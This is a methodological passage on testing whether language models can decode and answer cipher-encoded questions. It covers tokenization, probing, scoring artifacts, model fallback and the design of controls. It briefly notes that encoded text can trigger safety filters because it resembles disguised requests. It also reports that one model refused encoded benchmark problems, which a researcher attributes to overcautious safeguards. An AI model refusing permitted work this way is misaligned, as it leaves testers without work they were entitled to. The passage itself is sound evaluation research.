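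The post suggests that the explanation may be how tokenizers split rare characters. A computer stores each of these symbols as four bytes, and a tokenizer that has no token for the whole symbol splits it into smaller pieces. In one public tokenizer, the symbol for "a" becomes tokens 43120, 223 and 94, while the symbol for "b" becomes 43120, 223 and 95. The first two tokens are the same for every lower-case letter, so a model could ignore them and translate only the third, which would make the task a simple substitution.

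This explanation has gaps. A model has no access to the numbers of its tokens, so their order doesn't help it directly, and the post calls the pattern only a vague hint. Claude's tokenizer isn't public. The post also can't explain why a model would have learned this substitution.

One clue is that the last byte is always 64 more than the number of the plain letter. When Unicode text is stored, the last byte holds the final six bits of the symbol's number, and these match the letter's because 118784 is a multiple of 64. If models rely on this match, other large multiples of 64 should also work as shifts, at least where the tokenizer splits the symbols in the same way. A shift of 118785 should be harder, because each last byte would match the next letter of the alphabet. In the post, slightly larger shifts did fail, though GPT-4o could still read some of the text at 118785.

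Erziev hypothesizes that models remove the filler tokens, guess the cipher and map the result to the same concept as the plain word, but calls this "pure speculation" because the effect is strongest in commercial models whose workings are hidden. The evidence comes from the models' replies and a tokenizer, so it shows that the models can decode the text but not what happens inside them. The models also only had to give the decoded message, so the blog post didn't test recall.

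### Facts a model encodes but doesn't state

When a model decodes a question but answers it wrongly, the right answer may still be detectable inside the model. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared what three small models stated with what a probe could find inside them, using about 1,700 plain English questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

They measured knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers:

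K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

The incorrect answers came from the model itself, which answered each question 1,000 times. For the external scores, Gekhman and colleagues used the probability that the model would write an answer, or the probability that it would call the answer true when asked. For the internal score, they used a linear probe on the model's state after it had read the question and a proposed answer. They trained the probe on other questions.

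One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, so there were eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, its judgements of truth did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. But the probe gave the two correct answers scores of only 0.47 and 0.08, so it would have rejected both if it had been used to classify each answer as correct or incorrect.

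On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, the model never gave a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one.

Gekhman and colleagues say that the model knows the answer perfectly in these cases, which somewhat overstates the result. The probe is given the correct answer among the candidates, so it shows that the model's activity distinguishes that answer, much as a person might recognise a name they couldn't recall. The probe may also have partly learned what plausible answers look like in general. Since they didn't change the model's activity, the result is a correlation and can't show that the model uses this information when it answers.

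Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32%. So for many of these facts, the main obstacle was producing the correct answer at all. Such a fact may still be inside the knowledge boundary as Yin and colleagues define it, because Gekhman and colleagues tried only one wording of each question.

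A researcher could use the same method on encoded questions by training the probe on plain English and applying it to the model's state after a ROT13 question and several possible answers in English. If the probe still ranked Paris above Lyon when the model replied with nonsense, the model had probably decoded the question but failed to produce the reply. If the probe failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent the answer in a way that a probe trained on English can't detect.

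## What else can make an encoded question fail

Most people who test commercial models can't record what happens inside them and see only the reply. A reply can be missing or marked wrong for reasons unrelated to whether the model can read the cipher or knows the fact. A safety filter may have blocked the question, or a scoring program may have rejected a correct answer because of an extra word.

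### Nonsense codes and missing answers

*Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 30 long problems. Each one chains together two to thirteen smaller problems from different fields, so a calculation may depend on the result of a web search. Some of the problems were also encoded. A program replaced each word, number and symbol with three letters in angle brackets, so that "bottle" might become `<AvY>`. The code deliberately reuses the same letters with different capitals for different words. The prompt explained the code and supplied the dictionary, so the models only had to look up each entry, though the longest problems required more than 10,000 lookups. The program also padded the encoded problems with 7,813 characters of invented, irrelevant user preferences.

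The models solved a third of the problems on average, and GPT-5.5 did best with 43.3%. Of the 90 replies, 30 were correct and 20 gave wrong answers. The other 40, two thirds of the failures, contained no answer that the scoring program could read. According to Swayne, many models stopped before answering or reached a limit on their use of tools.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest readable answers, but only one of them was wrong. Swayne notes that it would have come first if it had been equally accurate on all the problems. That seems optimistic, since the problems it didn't answer were probably harder.

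Seven of the problems were longer than 15,000 characters, and four of those were encoded. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved one of the seven. Claude Opus 4.7 solved none, but it refused all four encoded ones, which Swayne attributes to overcautious safeguards, so its failure on those four is no evidence that it couldn't use the dictionary. The results also don't show how much the encoding lowered the other two models' scores, because the encoded problems were longer and full of irrelevant text, and there are no scores for the same problems in plain English.

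### Refusals that look like wrong answers

Encoded text can trigger a safety filter even when the question is harmless. The filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, base64 and other cipher-like text can trigger them by mistake because it may resemble an attempt to disguise a request. The page advises users to avoid such text, but testers can't follow that advice if they need to ask a question in base64.

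Such refusals kept three Claude models out of *Base64Bench*. Models or their filters blocked the task more often when a string resembled a real password or access key, so the test used made-up formats. If a tester drops the refused questions, the remaining ones may not be representative, and the score may be too high or too low.

A refusal is easy to miss in automated tests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, explains that software receives a refusal from a newer Claude model as a normal, successful reply, with a separate field marking it as a refusal. If the filter acted before the model wrote anything, the text is empty. A scoring program that checks only the text will count the refusal as a wrong answer. The UK AI Security Institute makes Inspect, a program for running tests on models. The *Fallbacks* page of Inspect's manual says the zero typically given for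 a refusal is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Inspect has a setting that reports refusals as errors instead.

Asking a model to show its work can also cause refusals. Some Claude models have a filter against requests to reproduce their internal reasoning, and Anthropic says a common trigger is a "reasoning" section that the model must fill in before its answer. A tester might add such a section to see which letters the model misread. If the refusals begin only then, the new prompt caused them, not the cipher. Testers can still ask for a short explanation.

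### Who or what did the decoding

A tester can also get an answer from the wrong model. When a filter blocks a request to one Claude model, the system can pass it to another, usually less capable one. Programmers have to turn this on, and the reply then names the model that answered. In Anthropic's own apps, the company says, switching is on by default for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Someone who pastes a ROT13 question into the app to test Fable 5 could be testing a different model.

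A chatbot test may reveal little. In Sweigart's ROT13 test in April 2026, a filter stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from responding. Sweigart then switched to Claude Sonnet 4, which couldn't respond either.

The models that did reply all understood the message, but they may have decoded it in different ways. DeepSeek's quick model reasoned in writing for 21 seconds, and the app displayed all of its reasoning. It guessed that the message was in ROT13 and worked through nearly all of it letter by letter. For example, it worked out that P is the 16th letter, that 16 + 13 = 29, and that 29 − 26 = 3, which is C. OpenAI's Instant 5.2 reasoned for seven seconds, but its app showed only a fragment of a summary, and Gemini 3 Pro's app showed a few polished sentences. From these, Sweigart couldn't tell whether the two models had spelled out each letter or recognised whole words.

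Testers can't always prevent hidden reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning couldn't be switched off completely, so *Base64Bench* ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting. The paper recorded no reasoning tokens, however.

A chatbot may also have decoded the question by running code. In that case, its answer shows only that it recognised the encoding and chose the right tool. That may be all a user cares about, but it is poor evidence that the model itself has learned the rule. *Relay-Bench* encouraged models to use every available tool, so its scores measure a different skill from scores on tests that forbid tools.

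### Ten ciphers, day after day

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models the same set of short tasks over two weeks in August 2026. Most of the models took the test every day, without tools. Ten of the tasks are ciphers, and the prompt always states the rule. In one, the letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25 and each number x becomes 25 − x, so HOZBVW decodes to SLAYED. Harder ciphers multiply the number before shifting it, or change the shift with the letter's position. Some of the answers contain deliberate spelling mistakes, so a model that guesses a plausible word gets them wrong.

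The paper reports an average accuracy of roughly 50 to 60% on the ciphers, but the 17 models in its results table average 72%, and those on the daily schedule average about 67%. Neither average describes a typical model, because twelve of the 17 scored 84% or more and four scored 15% or less.

Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model in the test, was one of those four. It scored 15%, compared with 73% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 and 100% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 can probably reverse the alphabet, since it solved 76% of the logic puzzles in the same test. The prompt asked for only the decoded word, but Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report that Anthropic's models often added their reasoning. The researchers counted such replies as wrong even when the word was right, because they also wanted to test whether models follow instructions.

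That may explain Fable 5's score, but its safety filter could also have blocked some of the ciphers. Claude Opus 5 has a safety filter too, though, and scored 85%. A reply that took more than five minutes also counted as a failure. The published results don't separate wrong letters, extra text, refusals and timeouts, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether Fable 5 has trouble with ciphers.

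Scores also moved from day to day, enough for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to swap places more than once. The paper reports this movement for all the tasks together, not for the ciphers alone. Some movement is inevitable, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model solves each of ten ciphers 85% of the time, independently, the standard deviation of its daily score is

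√(0.85 × 0.15 / 10) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. It could easily score 70% one day and 100% the next without any change to the model.

Companies do change models after release. In a trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell between 26 and 27 July, and OpenAI announced on 29 July that it had changed the model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suspect a connection. But the score on 26 July was the model's highest ever, so a fall the next day would be unsurprising even if the model had not changed. They also cite a stronger example from Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

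In a paired design, a tester should ask the plain and encoded questions in the same period, preferably alternating between them. Otherwise, a change to the model between the two halves of the test could look like an effect of the cipher.

### When the scoring is at fault

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in other studies comes from how those studies scored the answers. It tested seven models on six sets of questions, each with 12 prompt templates. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format, but not the content of the questions.

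The multiple-choice questions were scored in two ways. In the older method, a program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write a reply. This can go wrong when the model would have begun its reply differently, for example with "The answer is", because the options may then all have tiny probabilities. In the newer method, the model writes a reply, and a second language model judges whether the reply means the same as the correct answer.

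On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the older method gave Gemma 2 9B scores from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. With the judge, its average was about 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible for 12 scores with such a small standard deviation. It may be a misprint for 1.7.) The ranking of four freely downloadable models also became much more consistent across templates. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

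A good scoring program can work as well as a judge. When Hua and colleagues scored answers to mathematics problems with a program that recognises equivalent expressions, the rankings were about as stable as the judge's.

More recent evidence supports their criticism of strict scoring. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:". They scored the replies with a standard pattern-matching program and with a language-model judge, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. The program underestimated Llama 3 70B by 30 points on mathematics problems, almost entirely because it couldn't find the answer in the reply. It underestimated Qwen3 32B by 24 points on multiple-choice questions, where it usually found the correct answer but marked it wrong. As a result, Qwen3 32B fell about 18 places in the ranking.

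These findings cast doubt on any test of encoded questions that requires an exact match, including the ciphers in *GardenBench*. A paired design doesn't fully solve the problem. The comparison is still roughly fair if the scoring program rejects one in ten correct replies to both plain and encoded questions. But a model that has just decoded a question may be more likely to explain what it did, and the program may then reject more of its correct replies to encoded questions than to plain ones.

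Strict scoring can't explain most of the errors in the decoding experiments, though. No reasonable judge would have accepted GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse, and tests with random strings require every character to be right. Hua and colleagues tested only templates in readable English, so their results can't show that a model handles ROT13 better than its scores suggest.

Wording can still change whether a model answers correctly when the question is in ordinary English. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. The figure was only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, so at least one template changed the result for nearly half of them. The average score can stay the same because some questions go from wrong to right while others go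 from right to wrong, but these changes matter when testing whether a model knows a particular fact.

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may standardise the wording and so make a question easier for other models. Even so, in their tests the worst paraphrase lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points on average, with the model on its lowest reasoning setting.

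*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured the distance between the internal states of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for two prompts with the same meaning. The distance grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Part of this growth may occur because the numbers inside such models tend to get larger from layer to layer. But forcing the two states to be identical at one layer made the model's outputs more alike, which is better evidence that the difference matters.

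In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how combinations of words affect a model's preference for the right answer. When they asked a model which animal doesn't lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt made it choose the wrong animal. The combined effect of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even in examples where the answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important effects were unstable.

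Both studies measure the probability of a particular next token, not the correctness of a written reply, so neither refutes Hua and colleagues. They do show that strict text matching can't be the only source of sensitivity.

A language model used as the judge can also be sensitive to how its prompt is worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judging prompts with the same meaning sometimes led to different verdicts on the same questions, even when the researchers took the majority verdict from 20 trials. If the answer is encoded, the judge would also have to read the cipher. It is safer to decode the reply with an ordinary program, as Carlini did with the base64 question about Washington, before judging whether it is correct.

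### Separating decoding from answering

Once the refusals and scoring errors are out of the way, a tester can split the accuracy on encoded questions into two parts:

P(right) = P(decoded) × P(right | decoded) + P(not decoded) × P(right | not decoded)

P(right | decoded) is the share of correct answers among the questions the model decoded correctly. The last term is usually small but needn't be zero, because a model may guess, or may misread a few letters and still recognise the question.

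In an invented example, a model gets 90% of 1,000 questions right in plain English and 45% when they are encoded. It decodes 60% of the encoded questions correctly, and answers 72% of those and 4.5% of the rest correctly. The formula gives 0.60 × 0.72 + 0.40 × 0.045 = 0.432 + 0.018 = 0.45, which matches the model's accuracy on the encoded questions.

The raw gap between plain and encoded accuracy is 45 points. Among the questions that the model decoded, accuracy is 72%, which is 18 points below the 90% for plain questions. Those 18 points may not measure the effect of the encoding alone, because the 90% comes from all the questions and the ones the model decoded may be easier. They may be shorter, for instance, or about more famous people whose names are easier to recognise.

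The right comparison is with plain accuracy on the same 600 questions. Suppose that this is 95%:

| Questions (invented) | Number | Right in plain English | Right when encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded correctly | 600 | 570 (95%) | 432 (72%) |
| Not decoded | 400 | 330 (82.5%) | 18 (4.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 450 (45%) |

The gap on the decoded questions is therefore 23 points, not 18. The table also shows that of the 450 correct answers the model lost, 312 were on questions it couldn't decode and 138 were on questions it had decoded correctly.

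Those 138 losses can have several causes. Combining decoding with answering may add difficulty, as it did with Shi and colleagues' emoji code. If the answer also has to be in code, the model may have made its mistake while encoding it. Letting the model decode the question in one turn and answer in plain English in the next would help distinguish these causes.

A tester can't easily tell which questions the model decoded. If the tester asks for the decoded text in the same reply as the answer, writing it out may help the model answer. If the tester asks in a separate chat, the model may decode the question there but not in the chat where it answers, or the reverse. Some questions then end up in the wrong group in the table, which makes the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

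A model can also write correct steps and then copy the result incorrectly. Musawi and Lu report a case in which GPT-4o had to decode the nonsense words "rakibo zlmqwe" and gave the wrong final answer after reasoning correctly. Scoring the steps and the final answer separately would reveal this error.

The results also depend on how "decoded" is defined. If the model reads "France" as "Frence", it can still answer the question, but a strict comparison would put the answer in the second group. A tester can report results for both an exact match and one that allows a few wrong letters.

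Refusals need to be counted separately from failed attempts to decode. If the model in the example had refused 200 of the 400 questions that count as not decoded, it would have decoded 600 of the 800 it attempted, or 75% instead of 60%.

### Controls for a sound test

Each rival explanation calls for a different check:

| Possible cause of a wrong answer | Check |
|---|---|
| The model can't read the code | Ask it only to decode the question |
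| It doesn't know the fact | Ask in plain English, several times |
| A filter blocked the question | Count refusals and empty replies separately |
| Another model answered | Record which model produced each reply |
| Reasoning or tools varied | Fix the settings and log every use of a tool |
| The prompt is long or cluttered | Add the same amount of irrelevant plain text |
| The answer is hard to encode | Allow a plain answer to the encoded question |
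| The scoring is too strict | Compare a strict and a lenient program, and read some replies |
| The model changed, or its answers vary | Use a fixed version and repeat both forms in the same period |

A test with people can show whether the altered questions are harder in themselves, as in the trial with respelled linguistics puzzles.

The way testers choose questions can also create a drop in score, even if the encoding has no effect. Testers sometimes keep only the questions that a model has answered correctly in plain English, so every failure on the encoded version seems to be caused by the encoding. But if the model answers such questions correctly 90% of the time, it will miss about a tenth of them on a second try in plain English. Testers should therefore compare the encoded score with the score from a new plain-English run, not with 100%.

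Very high scores hide differences between models. GPT-5.5 solved all ten ciphers in *GardenBench*, but it may not be able to solve every cipher of that kind. A model that solves three quarters of such ciphers would still get all ten right about 6% of the time, since 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056. Two models that both score 100% may differ a lot on longer or rarer ciphers. A tester can make the questions harder, or count the tokens the model uses, as McCoy and colleagues did with o1.

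Very low scores also make it hard to tell whether a code hurts performance. On the longest problems in *Relay-Bench*, the two models that didn't refuse the encoded ones solved one in seven, so even a code that made the problems much harder could hardly have lowered the scores.

### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

A model must get every stage right to answer an encoded question correctly, so a single mistake is enough to produce a wrong answer. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the invented model knows exactly the 90% of facts that it gets right in plain English. Suppose also that it correctly answers half of the encoded questions about these facts, and guesses correctly on 2% of those about the other facts. It then gets about 45% of all the encoded questions right, as before.

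A model is 25 times as likely to answer an encoded question correctly if it knows the fact (50% against 2%), so a correct answer raises the probability that it knows the fact from 90% to 99.6%. It is only about twice as likely to answer wrongly if it doesn't know the fact (98% against 50%), so a wrong answer lowers that probability only to 82%, and the model probably still knows the fact.

A correct answer is weaker evidence that the model knows a fact when the answer is easy to guess. If the question has four options, a model that doesn't know the answer will still be right 25% of the time. A model that knows it but decodes the question only half the time will be right about 62.5% of the time, because it can guess when decoding fails. A correct answer is then only 2.5 times as likely if the model knows the fact. The answer may also come from a Python program or from another model that answered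 after a refusal, in which case it shows what the whole system can do, but not what the model under test knows.

Repeating a failed question helps only if the cause of failure varies between attempts. If each encoded attempt fails independently, three failures reduce the probability that the model knows the fact from 90% to about 54%. But if a filter blocks every base64 message, the model will fail whether or not it knows the fact, and even a hundred failures leave the probability at 90%.
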